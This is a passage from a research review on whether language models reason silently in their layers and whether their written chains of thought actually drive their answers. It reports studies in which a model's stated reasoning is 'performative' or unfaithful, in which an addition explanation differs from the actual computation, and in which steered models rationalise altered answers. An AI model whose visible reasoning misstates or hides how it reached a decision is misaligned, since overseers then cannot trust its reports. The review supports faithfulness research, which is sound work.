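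### When the second lookup comes too late

A forward pass goes through the layers only once. Suppose a model stores the capital of Texas in layer 15 but doesn't retrieve the fact that Dallas is in Texas until layer 20. The model contains both facts, but by the time it has identified Texas, it has already passed the layer that stores the capital.

Biran and colleagues tested this explanation with back-patching. They took a state from a later layer, put it into an earlier layer, and continued the forward pass, which gave the model another chance to use the bridge entity to look up the second fact. This corrected up to 66% of the failures. They counted a failure as corrected if any of the patches they tried gave the right answer, so some of these successes may be luck. Still, the result suggests that many failures occurred because the model completed the first step too late, not because it lacked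 the knowledge.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined the same problem in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 invented facts. The model saw every fact on its own, as well as two-step questions that used only 95% of the facts. After long training, it answered new two-step questions perfectly if both facts had appeared in the two-step training questions, and it improved considerably if only the second fact had. If the second fact had not appeared in them, accuracy stayed near chance, even though the model could state each fact separately.

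One explanation is that lower and upper layers learn different functions. When the model is asked for a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, and its upper layers only have to turn that answer into an output token. In a two-step question, the lower layers find the bridge entity, which is the answer to the first step, so the upper layers have to do the second lookup. They learn to do this only for facts that appeared as second steps in training.

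To check this, the researchers trained the upper layers further on the unpractised facts, presented as internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy on the two-step questions the model had failed rose substantially, though this training included no two-step questions. They also built a looped model, in which the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the bridge entity passes a second time through the layers that hold the single facts. The looped model answered 97% of questions correctly when only the second fact was unpractised, and 84% when both were. On questions in ordinary English built from real facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

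Writing the bridge entity has the same effect as the loop. If the model writes "Texas", the word enters the bottom layer on the next pass, and finding the capital becomes a single lookup. This explains how a written step can help with a question that requires very little depth, as in Pengmei and colleagues' chained-facts task.

### Real steps and memorised associations

A model can answer a two-step question correctly without taking both steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States. A model could get this right without using her birth year, because her name often appears near "United States" in training text, or because the United States is a common answer to such questions.

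They therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. According to Pan and colleagues, removing such shortcuts reduces accuracy by nearly a factor of three. Patchscopes readings also show that models build an internal representation of the bridge entity when they reason through it, but not on questions that allow a shortcut. The fall in accuracy may overstate how much models rely on associations, because the remaining questions probably concern less familiar combinations of facts, which could be harder for other reasons.

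Invented facts make it easier to rule out memorized answers. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on such facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. That success is good evidence of silent reasoning, since the models can't have seen the invented subject and the real answer together. The failure with two invented facts fits the explanation based on layers, because the models had no practice using a fact learned only in fine-tuning as a second step.

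Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small models on single facts of the form *a* → *b* and *b* → *c*, then tested whether they could find *c* from *a* without any two-step training. The models failed until the training data also included examples in which *b* leads to itself, which Lin and colleagues call an identity bridge. Without these examples, nothing in the training data requires the model to treat *b* as an answer and *b* as part of a question as the same thing.

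This looks like two-step reasoning, but their analysis points to a direct association. Even a model with one layer and uniform attention, which cannot do one lookup after another, could answer the questions. It gives each possible answer *y* a score by adding one number for each token in the question:

$$\text{score}(y) = W_{a,y} + W_{r_1,y} + W_{r_2,y}$$

The two relation tokens mostly determine what kind of entity comes out, so the subject *a* itself has to favour the right *c*. Lin and colleagues show how this comes about:

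1. Training on *b* → *b* and *b* → *c* gives the token *b* high scores for both *b* and *c*.
2. Training on *a* → *b* requires *a* to have a high score for *b*.
3. Gradient descent tends to find solutions that reuse a few shared patterns, so *a* acquires much the same pattern as *b*, including the high score for *c*.

When the model gets the two-step question, it already links *a* to *c* and doesn't have to find *b*. GPT-2-style models had similar score patterns. As the number of different first relations for each subject rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in both kinds of model. We would expect this from an association, because each subject is then linked to nine answers and the model has to pick the one that answers the question. Lin and colleagues also report that when mainstream models fine-tuned on such facts answered correctly, they had formed a direct link from subject to answer.

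By contrast, the eight-layer model in the experiment with practised facts reached its answers through the bridge entity. It still answered correctly when the researchers replaced its state for the bridge entity with a state for the same entity taken from another fact, but random noise in that place lowered its accuracy. The model was trained on 273,600 two-step examples, about seven for each practised fact, while Lin and colleagues' models were trained on none. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary text often contains too few connected facts to teach real two-step lookup, and that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of steps.

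### The order of the steps on longer questions

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, challenge the idea that models resolve each step in a later layer than the one before. They applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps, using only questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it knew. For each entity, they recorded the earliest layer at which they could read it. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers:

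| Steps in the question | First bridge entity, read at the subject | Final answer, read at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The bridge entity appears well before the answer on two-step questions, as in the earlier studies, but the answer appears first on four-step questions. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion and found that it became more common as questions got longer. They propose that shallow layers recall many related facts at once, including some that belong to later steps, and that attention in deeper layers picks out the answer.

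An answer that can be read from a model's early layers may have little to do with how the model reaches its final answer. The wording at the end of a question narrows down the likely answers, so an early layer might contain "English" just because the question asks for a language. To test whether the early signal matters, Liu and colleagues disrupted states in the early layers. In GPT-J, disrupting the last few tokens lowered the probability of the correct answer more than disrupting the subject did. In Llama 3, the stronger model, disrupting the last few tokens had much less effect than disrupting the subject. Weaker models may therefore rely on early associations with the question's wording, while stronger models mostly do not.

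The findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Most of the evidence for a strict order comes from two-step questions or synthetic data, and Liu and colleagues found no inversion on two-step questions. Some evidence also comes from longer tasks. Pan and colleagues cite a small transformer, trained to find paths through trees, that climbed one level of the tree per layer. The studies conflict on whether ordinary pretrained models follow such an order on longer questions about real facts, and the inversion results make that hard to assume. The identity bridge also shows that a model can answer two-step questions correctly without doing the steps in any order.

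### How many steps current models can take silently

The most recent figures come from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested open models with reasoning turned off on chains of real facts, such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It used a chain only if the model could answer each single-fact question in it, so a wrong answer can't simply mean that the model didn't know a fact. It also dropped chains in which Wikidata, the source of the facts, directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in the chain. This removes some likely shortcuts, though two entities can appear together in training text without such a link.

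The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly from memory, but none exceeded 12% on questions with four or more steps. If the models wrote down each bridge entity, every step would be a single lookup that they are known to get right. A chain of thought could therefore in principle recover almost all of the missing 36 to 63 points on two-step questions.

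These figures also suggest how much associations can inflate scores on other tests. Based on Liu and colleagues' counts, Llama 3 8B answered 59% of two-step questions correctly when it knew the individual facts, and 41% of three-step and 41% of four-step questions. Its four-step score is more than three times that of much larger models from 2026, but an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to be that much better at combining four facts. The two sets of questions differ in several ways, but a likely reason for the gap is that many of the older questions can be answered by association or a good guess.

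Models do much better when the facts are in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and added 16 other chains as decoys. All three models answered every two-step question correctly and at least 94% of three-step questions. Kimi's accuracy fell to 81% on four steps, 58% on five and 29% on six. One reason models do better with facts in the prompt may be that attention heads can read those facts at many layers, whereas a memorised fact may be available only at the layers that store it.

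With real names in the prompt, the models answered 36% to 71% of six-step questions correctly, compared with 4% to 29% with invented names and 2% to 6% from memory alone. Having every fact available both in the prompt and from memory may have helped. But the prompt also listed the candidate answers, so even a weak association between the subject and the correct answer might have been enough for a model to choose it.

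Following links through a network is harder, even when the prompt contains the whole network. Given a list of links among 50 to 60 nodes, the same models named a direct neighbour of a node at least 99% of the time, but a node exactly two links away only 9% to 40% of the time. Roughly one node in seven is two links away in networks like these, so the worst of these results are no better than picking a node at random.

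Models also seem to need a lot of training before they can combine facts from the prompt without writing out the steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed the birth years of three people, named three more who each shared a birth year with someone in the first group, and asked when one of the second group was born. No model reliably beat random guessing, which would be right a third of the time. Changing the architecture, the wording or the answer format didn't help. This is not a fixed limit of transformers, because the much larger open models got perfect scores on two-step questions about facts in the prompt.

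### An internal method that the model does not describe

A model can also carry out silent steps that are very different from the ones it writes, as addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows. Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model completes "36 + 59 =". One set of features estimates that the sum is in the low nineties. Another set works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combines these results to get 95, without adding the digits from right to left and carrying the one.

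When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The model learned to explain addition from text written by people, but it learned to do addition separately, through training to predict the right number, so its explanation doesn't have to match how it calculates.

The model's explanation is clearly unfaithful, but it provides little evidence about whether written steps cause the gains from chain of thought. The model gave the explanation after the answer, so the explanation couldn't have contributed to it. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, later passes could have used the 15 and the carried 1, and the model might then have actually reached 95 by the school method. Even then, the parallel method might have produced the 15. A chain of thought can correctly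 describe the order of the written results but leave out how the model computed each one.

### Training a model to stop writing its steps

*From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced step-by-step internalisation, a training method meant to move reasoning steps from the text into the model's layers. The model first learns to write a full chain of thought. Training then removes the steps one at a time until only the question and the answer remain. After each removal, the model has to compute the missing step in its layers, but it can still write any steps that remain.

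Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a version of this works for a form of parity. The input is a row of bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a secret subset of them. This is easy to learn with written intermediate products but extremely hard to learn from questions and answers alone, because a model that has found most of the subset still does no better than guessing and gets almost no signal that it is close.

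Suppose the secret subset has eight bits. The full chain gives four products of two bits, then two products of four bits, then the final product, which makes seven results. The original method would remove them one by one. Huang, Zhu and colleagues instead remove a whole level at a time, so training takes three stages:

$$\text{stages} = \log_2 8 = 3$$

After training, each layer computes one level, and the model gives the answer in a single pass. The layers store the intermediate products in blank padding where the steps used to be, much as some models use filler tokens.

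The proof applies to a simplified transformer, in which the attention mask separates the levels and a fixed function replaces the learned MLP blocks. This transformer needs one layer for each level, so internalising the steps doesn't remove the limit on depth. Within that limit, the proof shows that written steps can cause a gain during training that remains after the steps are removed. A model that answers correctly without writing any steps may have been able to learn the task only because it was once trained with them.

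### Reasoning in continuous vectors

A different approach keeps the extra passes but drops the words. In COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought", the model doesn't choose a token at the end of each reasoning step. It takes the top-layer state *h* from the previous position and feeds it straight back in as the next input:

$$z_k = h^{(L)}_{\ell_k - 1}$$

Here *z*ₖ is the *k*th continuous thought, *L* is the top layer and *ℓ*ₖ is the thought's position. Each thought is a vector that returns a result to the bottom layer, as a written token does but filler does not. The vector can hold far more information than a token. Training starts with written chains and gradually replaces their steps with vectors.

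The original COCONUT experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. ProntoQA and ProsQA are logic puzzles, and ProsQA requires more planning. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Before the answer | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Continuous vectors | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reproduced these scores closely but doubted that the vectors contained reasoning. They fine-tuned larger models to use either written chains or five continuous vectors, and then gave each question the chain or vectors from a different question. These are the results on MMLU for three of their four models:

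| Model | Accuracy with written chain, own → swapped | Answers changed | Accuracy with vectors, own → swapped | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 43.4 | 52.8% | 60.9 → 61.0 | 17.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2 → 37.3 | 62.3% | 71.3 → 69.9 | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5 → 23.7 | 74.9% | 74.4 → 71.0 | 23.1% |

Swapping the vectors hardly changed accuracy, so the models didn't need the information in them to answer these questions. But MMLU is a poor test of whether models use such information, since even written chains add little there except on questions with calculations. The models had also learned to use the vectors on logic puzzles, not exam questions. The large effect of swapping written chains may be partly due to copying, since a chain from another question can end with the wrong letter.

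Zhang, Tang and colleagues also tested how easily COCONUT models learn shortcuts. They trained Llama 3 8B on MMLU questions rearranged so that C was correct about 75% of the time. On a balanced test, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were then C, compared with about 30% after normal training. In a second experiment, they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and added passages full of information related to the correct answer that didn't state it. The trained model scored nearly 100% when a test passage pointed to the right answer, 13% with no added passage, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer.

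The continuous vectors may not have caused these failures, because training on such data strongly rewards any model for following the passage. Zhang, Tang and colleagues point out that errors rose from 20% to nearly 100% between the first round of training, which used only written chains, and the second, which introduced vectors. But the second round also gave the model more practice with the shortcut, and they don't report results for a model given the same amount of training on written chains alone.

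Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that a simple linear map could recover the model's internal states during a written chain from its continuous vectors, which suggests that the vectors contain compressed reasoning steps. They then intervened on the vectors to see how often the answer changed:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
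|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector towards an answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector to make the correct answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Use the vectors from another question | 2.5% |
| Use the written chain from another question | 95.0% |

The targeted edits show that the vectors can affect the answer, but not that they normally supply it. The most effective edit was calculated to favour the correct answer, and adjusting almost any input to a neural network for that purpose can change its output. Removing the vectors is a better test of what they contribute. This changed only 10.7% of the answers, so it can't have lowered accuracy by more than 10.7 percentage points.

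Only 48.3% of the transplants moved the model towards the other question's answer, about what we would expect by chance, and the shifts were tiny. Chang and colleagues nevertheless interpret this result as evidence that the vectors carry a reasoning plan. They also used their findings to adjust the vectors while the model was answering, which raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 0.4 to 1.8 points. These gains are consistent but too small to establish how much of the reasoning takes place in the vectors.

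The experimental results therefore conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. In both studies, replacing a question's vectors with those from another question had little effect, while replacing its written chain had a large effect. The vectors have some causal influence, but these models seem to compute their answers mostly without them.

Continuous vectors have also not matched written steps on school mathematics. In Chang and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B solved 44.8% of GSM8K problems with COCONUT and 60.7% with CODI, which compresses a written chain into vectors. In Mehrafarin and colleagues' patching experiments, the same base model solved 84.6% with an ordinary chain of thought, but the comparison is rough because training and prompts differed.

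## Answers settled before the written reasoning ends

The second premise of the non-causal argument is that the model's answer is already fixed before it writes the chain of thought. Researchers can read the answer from a model's internal states before the first word of the chain on some tasks, but only partway through on many others. An early answer can help explain the gain only on questions that the model gets wrong when it answers directly.

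### Comparing internal states with the text

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. They cut each chain at many points and tried to predict the answer the model would eventually give:

- **Probe.** An attention probe reads the internal states up to the cut and learns which positions to give more weight. Ordinary linear probes, which read one position at a time, did little better than chance.
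- **Forced answer.** A prompt makes the model choose A, B, C or D at once.
- **Monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial chain and names the answer it points to, or replies "N/A" if there isn't one yet.

When the probe or the forced answer is correct well before the monitor is, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, and the monitor became accurate later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved gradually.

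To measure the difference, they compared how steeply the accuracy curves rose over each 5% of the chain:

$$\text{gap} = |\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{monitor}}|$$

A gap near zero means that more text improves both predictions at the same rate.

| Model and benchmark | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
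| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The gap almost disappears on the harder questions for DeepSeek-R1, but only halves for GPT-OSS.

Boppana and colleagues think the gap on MMLU is large because its questions mostly test recall. A model that can recall the answer has it before writing anything, while the monitor can identify the answer only once the text points to it. Early answers therefore appear mainly on questions where chain of thought improves accuracy little.

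How early the answer appears also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. At the start of the chain, the probe was more accurate for larger models. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the chain.

An early answer can still change. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. Its early reasoning supported the answer that is correct for Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer.

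Such changes of direction in the text were less common when the model seemed certain. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These chains contained 0.020 reconsiderations, realisations or backtracks per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" in chains with large shifts in belief is too strong, because the confident chains still had them at a little under half the rate of the others. These moments also didn't reliably occur near changes in the probe's prediction.

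### A sudden jump partway through

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which the answer settles. They cut each chain after every sentence, added a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's confidence in its preferred answer. If *p*ᵢ is that confidence after sentence *i*, the commitment boundary *i*\* is the sentence with the largest increase:

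$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Every chain has a largest increase in confidence, even if confidence grows slowly, so the boundary means little unless that increase stands out. It stood out for GPT-OSS 20B on MATH-500, where it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was usually close either to its level without a chain or to its level after the full chain. In a mathematics problem, the largest increase may simply come where the model writes the result, and the model may spend the rest of the chain checking it.

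Where the boundary fell varied more between models than between tasks. Gemma 4 26B often settled after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43% to 68%. Changing numbers before the boundary altered the answer far more often than changing numbers after it.

Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer. They caution that this text may still have other uses, such as adjusting the model's confidence. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) uses a similar idea of commitment, placing it at the point where the answer stabilises before the model writes it, whether or not that answer is correct.

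Scalena and colleagues kept only chains that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by at least 0.5, on questions the model got wrong without the chain. Chain of thought produces its gain on questions like these. The model reached its final answer to them only after writing the part of the chain before the boundary.

Partway through their reasoning, some of these models were also confident in an answer other than their final one. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B's chains averaged 688 tokens when there was such a temporary answer and 306 when there wasn't. Researchers who took the temporary answer as final would have mispredicted the model's conclusion.

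Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes to detect, while a model was still writing, when it had settled on an answer. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55%, the best median across their models and benchmarks, though the figure in the paper's conclusion is 35%. The loss in accuracy depended on how strict the stopping rule was. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS 20B kept 89% of its full accuracy with 39% fewer tokens, and 98% with 26% fewer. On the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, its accuracy fell from 97% to 86% with only 6% fewer tokens. Stopping at the probe's signal still worked better than cutting every chain at the same percentage of its length.

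### Answers present before the first reasoning token

The most direct support for the premise comes from probes that read the model's state before it has written any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no questions on four tasks. They recorded the state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:" and averaged it separately for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction:

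$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The closer a new state's direction is to *w*, the more likely a "yes" is according to the probe. The probe's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" question above a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gains below are averages over the five models, in percentage points.

| Task | Average gain from a chain | Probe AUC before the chain |
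|---|---|---|
| Social norms | −0.2 | 0.993–0.998 |
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.988–1.000 |
| Sports | 9.4 | 0.808–0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 | 0.688–0.878 |

The probe was almost perfect on the two tasks where chain of thought produced hardly any average gain, and weakest on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues take this to mean that models do much of the logical deduction while writing the chain.

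Sports fits less well, because the probe did well there even though chains raised accuracy by 9.4 points. If the chain changes only a minority of answers, a probe can have a high AUC by predicting the unchanged answers well, even if it often fails on the ones the chain corrects. Cox and colleagues' overall scores don't separate these groups, so they don't show that, on the questions that produced the gain, the model had the correct answer early.

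*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to whether a reasoning model calls a tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the choice with an AUC above 0.90 for Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks. The probe's AUC fell about 5% of the way through the chain, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early and final predictions agreed more than 80% of the time, so the chain may still have changed a fair number of decisions.

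### Pushing the model towards another answer

Both groups then used steering, adding a direction to the model's internal states while it runs. If adding the "yes" direction changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", the direction affects the answer and doesn't merely predict it.

Esakkiraja and colleagues report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. These are the percentages at the greatest strength they used, with 100 examples for each direction:

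| Model | When2Call, stop a call | When2Call, cause a call | BFCL, stop a call | BFCL, cause a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49 | 62 | 26 | 53 |
| Qwen3-4B, without reasoning | 18 | 29 | 20 | 27 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11 | 21 | 58 | 79 |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect is specific to the choice about tools. But steering failed on most examples in four of the eight conditions with reasoning.

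Steering was also more effective when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning. If the decision were fixed in advance and the text had no effect, we would expect steering to work about as often with the text as without it. The written reasoning may pass on the effect of steering, or the longer output may just give the intervention more tokens to act on.

The steered model often wrote a reason for its new decision. In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model normally explains that it can't play the song. With steering, it writes in its reasoning that the user might want the volume tool, and it sets the volume to 100.

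Cox and colleagues saw similar behaviour. On a question about sport, a steered model stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then gave the answer that follows from this. In other cases, the model stated true premises but gave an answer that contradicted them. They argue that these contradictions show that the written reasoning did not contribute to the change in the answer.

That argument has two weaknesses. First, Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including those that state the answer, so they acknowledge that they may have pushed the final choice directly. Second, steering can also damage the reasoning as a whole. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, GPT-5-mini classified 108 as having false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, 47 as having false premises that supported the answer, and 40 as having true premises that didn't support it. Steering along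 *w* still flipped more answers than equally large changes in unrelated directions, so general damage can't explain the whole effect.

For the reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B, Cox and colleagues' probe was much weaker on every task except anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect. They suggest that reasoning models determine more of the answer during the chain. The weak results could also come from the method, because GPT-OSS 20B uses a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering tests because they think such models need a different technique.

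### Arithmetic worked out along the way

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, found little sign that models settle on an answer early in multi-step arithmetic. A typical problem is A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?. The model copies the equations, writes B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, and finally A = 6. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable, layer and token position, and made sure no equation appeared in both the training and test problems.

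They tested nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters on this kind of problem. The figures are the ranges of the models' best probe accuracies.

| Value | Before the chain (%) | During the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B, one addition | 29–67 | 95–100 |
| A, the final answer | 18–26 | 93–100 |

The probe could hardly recover the final answer before the chain of thought began. Its accuracy was the same 17.8% for several models, which suggests that it was only predicting common digits. When Kudo and colleagues added an irrelevant equation such as C = 4 + 5, the probe never recovered C reliably, so Qwen2.5-7B may not fully calculate values that the answer doesn't depend on.

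They also replaced some of the model's internal states with states from other problems. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the states at "B = 2 + 3" in the question had almost no effect on whether the model wrote B = 5. Replacing the states where the model had copied that equation into its chain of thought changed the result. The final answer likewise depended mainly on states late in the chain. In other model families, the question had a weak influence.

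This is good evidence that the models compute these values as they write. It doesn't rule out that they could compute them earlier, because the examples in the prompt always included the steps, so the models didn't need to. Linear probes can also miss information that is spread over several positions, as they did for Boppana and colleagues. The patching results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on such probes.

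Kudo and colleagues say their results are compatible with those of Cox and colleagues, because a model can answer many sports questions from memory but has to work through a logical deduction.

### What an early reading might mean

A probe trained to predict the final answer may instead be detecting the name that the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidates. They read Qwen3.5-4B's state just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate. A probe for the next name was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% expected by chance.

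The probe could recover the final answer only when the model was about to state it. Its accuracy was 18.2%, no better than chance, sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 85.7% one token before. A high score so close to the stated answer is weak evidence of when the model made its choice.

This objection doesn't apply everywhere. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that read the whole chain so far, the final answer was much easier to recover than the next option mentioned. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so we can't tell which change reversed the result. Han and colleagues' result supports Boppana and colleagues' finding that answers to MMLU questions are present early.

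Difficulty can also inflate the score of a probe that predicts whether the answer will be correct. A model gets easy questions right more often, so the probe can score well just by detecting which questions are easy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that, in experiments with looped models, leaving difficulty out of the baseline made the internal states seem about three times as informative as they were. Predicting which of several answers the model will choose is a harder test, because difficulty alone doesn't reveal the choice.

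A first impression may be enough to answer a yes-or-no question. For example, one of Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions mentions an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, and once the model represents this as impossible, the answer follows. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts like impossibility rather than a stored answer. A bias towards "yes" on certain topics could also help the probes predict the answer. For tool choices, the prompt may reveal the decision, because some When2Call questions come with no tools.

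A probe can also recover a value that doesn't control the model's output. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could recover the carries in long additions from Olmo-3 7B, even before the chain of thought began. Dalton also replaced the model's states just before the relevant column with states from a problem with the opposite carry. But in 64 attempts, the model never gave the answer the new carry should have produced.

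### Easy questions and hard questions

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode their answers before the reasoning text, which is a fair summary for easy questions. When a model can answer from memory or a quick judgement, its answer is often present before the chain of thought, and much of the text has no effect on the choice. DeepSeek-R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU when Boppana and colleagues stopped it as soon as their probe was 95% confident, which saved 68% of the tokens. But on most such questions, direct answers are already nearly as accurate as those given after a chain of thought, so these questions contribute little to the gain from it.

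On harder questions, the model usually doesn't have the correct answer before it starts reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B solved 17.8% of Han and colleagues' puzzles when it answered directly, which is chance level, and 51.1% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen3.5-4B was almost always right on the same puzzles after reasoning, yet a probe at the end of the prompt predicted its final answer no better than chance.

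School arithmetic shows the same pattern. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen 2.5-3B was stopped after each step of its own chains on 200 GSM8K problems and made to answer. Given only the question, it answered 1.5% correctly. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer fewer than 4% after the first step, and its accuracy then rose gradually. Forcing an answer may underestimate what a model has worked out, but the probes on arithmetic and puzzles support the same conclusion.

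Models also commit to an answer later on harder problems. On MATH-500, *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) places the point of commitment 13% of the way through the chain for the easiest problems and 63% for the hardest. Even on the hardest problems, then, more than a third of the text came after the model had settled on its answer. Scalena and colleagues found that difficulty mattered less than the choice of model, perhaps because they had excluded questions a model could answer directly.

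## What happens to the answer when written steps are changed

The third premise of the non-causal argument is that changing the written steps does not change the answer. Researchers have tested this on the chains that models write in normal use, usually by changing one step at a time. Many steps have almost no effect on the answer when changed, but a few have a large effect.

### Six ways to change a chain

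| Test | What the researchers change | What they hold fixed | What the model does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Cut the chain after a chosen step | The question and the earlier steps | Answers at once |
| Inserted mistake | Make one step wrong | The question and the earlier steps | Answers at once or continues the chain |
| Paraphrase | Reword the steps | Their meaning | Answers at once or continues the chain |
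| Deletion | Remove one step | All the other steps | Answers at once |
| Resampling | Have the model write a sentence again | The question and the earlier steps | Continues the chain |
| Blocked attention | Stop later tokens from reading a sentence | The whole text | Predicts the existing text again |

The results depend heavily on whether the model can keep writing after the change. Suppose we change "b = 7" to "b = 8" in the earlier example. If the model has to answer immediately, we measure how much the answer depends directly on that step. If it can continue, it may use the wrong value and write "c = 16", or it may work out b again from the equations. A plan such as "let me convert this to decimal" hardly helps a model that has to answer immediately, but it can determine everything the model writes afterwards if it continues.

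### The first tests

Lanham and colleagues used several of these tests in 2023, on the same Anthropic model and eight benchmarks as in their filler experiment. The model's answer with a full chain differed from its direct answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems in AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Inserted mistakes also affected the model's answers far more on AQuA than on the science questions. AQuA was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which the chain raised accuracy substantially.

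Paraphrasing made almost no difference to accuracy, so the benefit didn't come from the exact wording. Lanham and colleagues also found that, on most tasks, the chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than those of larger models. They concluded that larger models reason less faithfully. But larger models also answer more questions correctly without a chain, which leaves fewer answers for the chain to change.

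### A score for each step

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* measures the effect of every step with a True-Thinking Score (TTS). The model has to answer immediately after step *s*, and the researchers record its confidence in *y*\*, the answer it gives after the full chain. They then shift the numbers in *s* by up to 3, which gives an altered step *s*′, and record the change in confidence:

$$\Delta(C) = P(y^* \mid q, C, s) - P(y^* \mid q, C, s')$$

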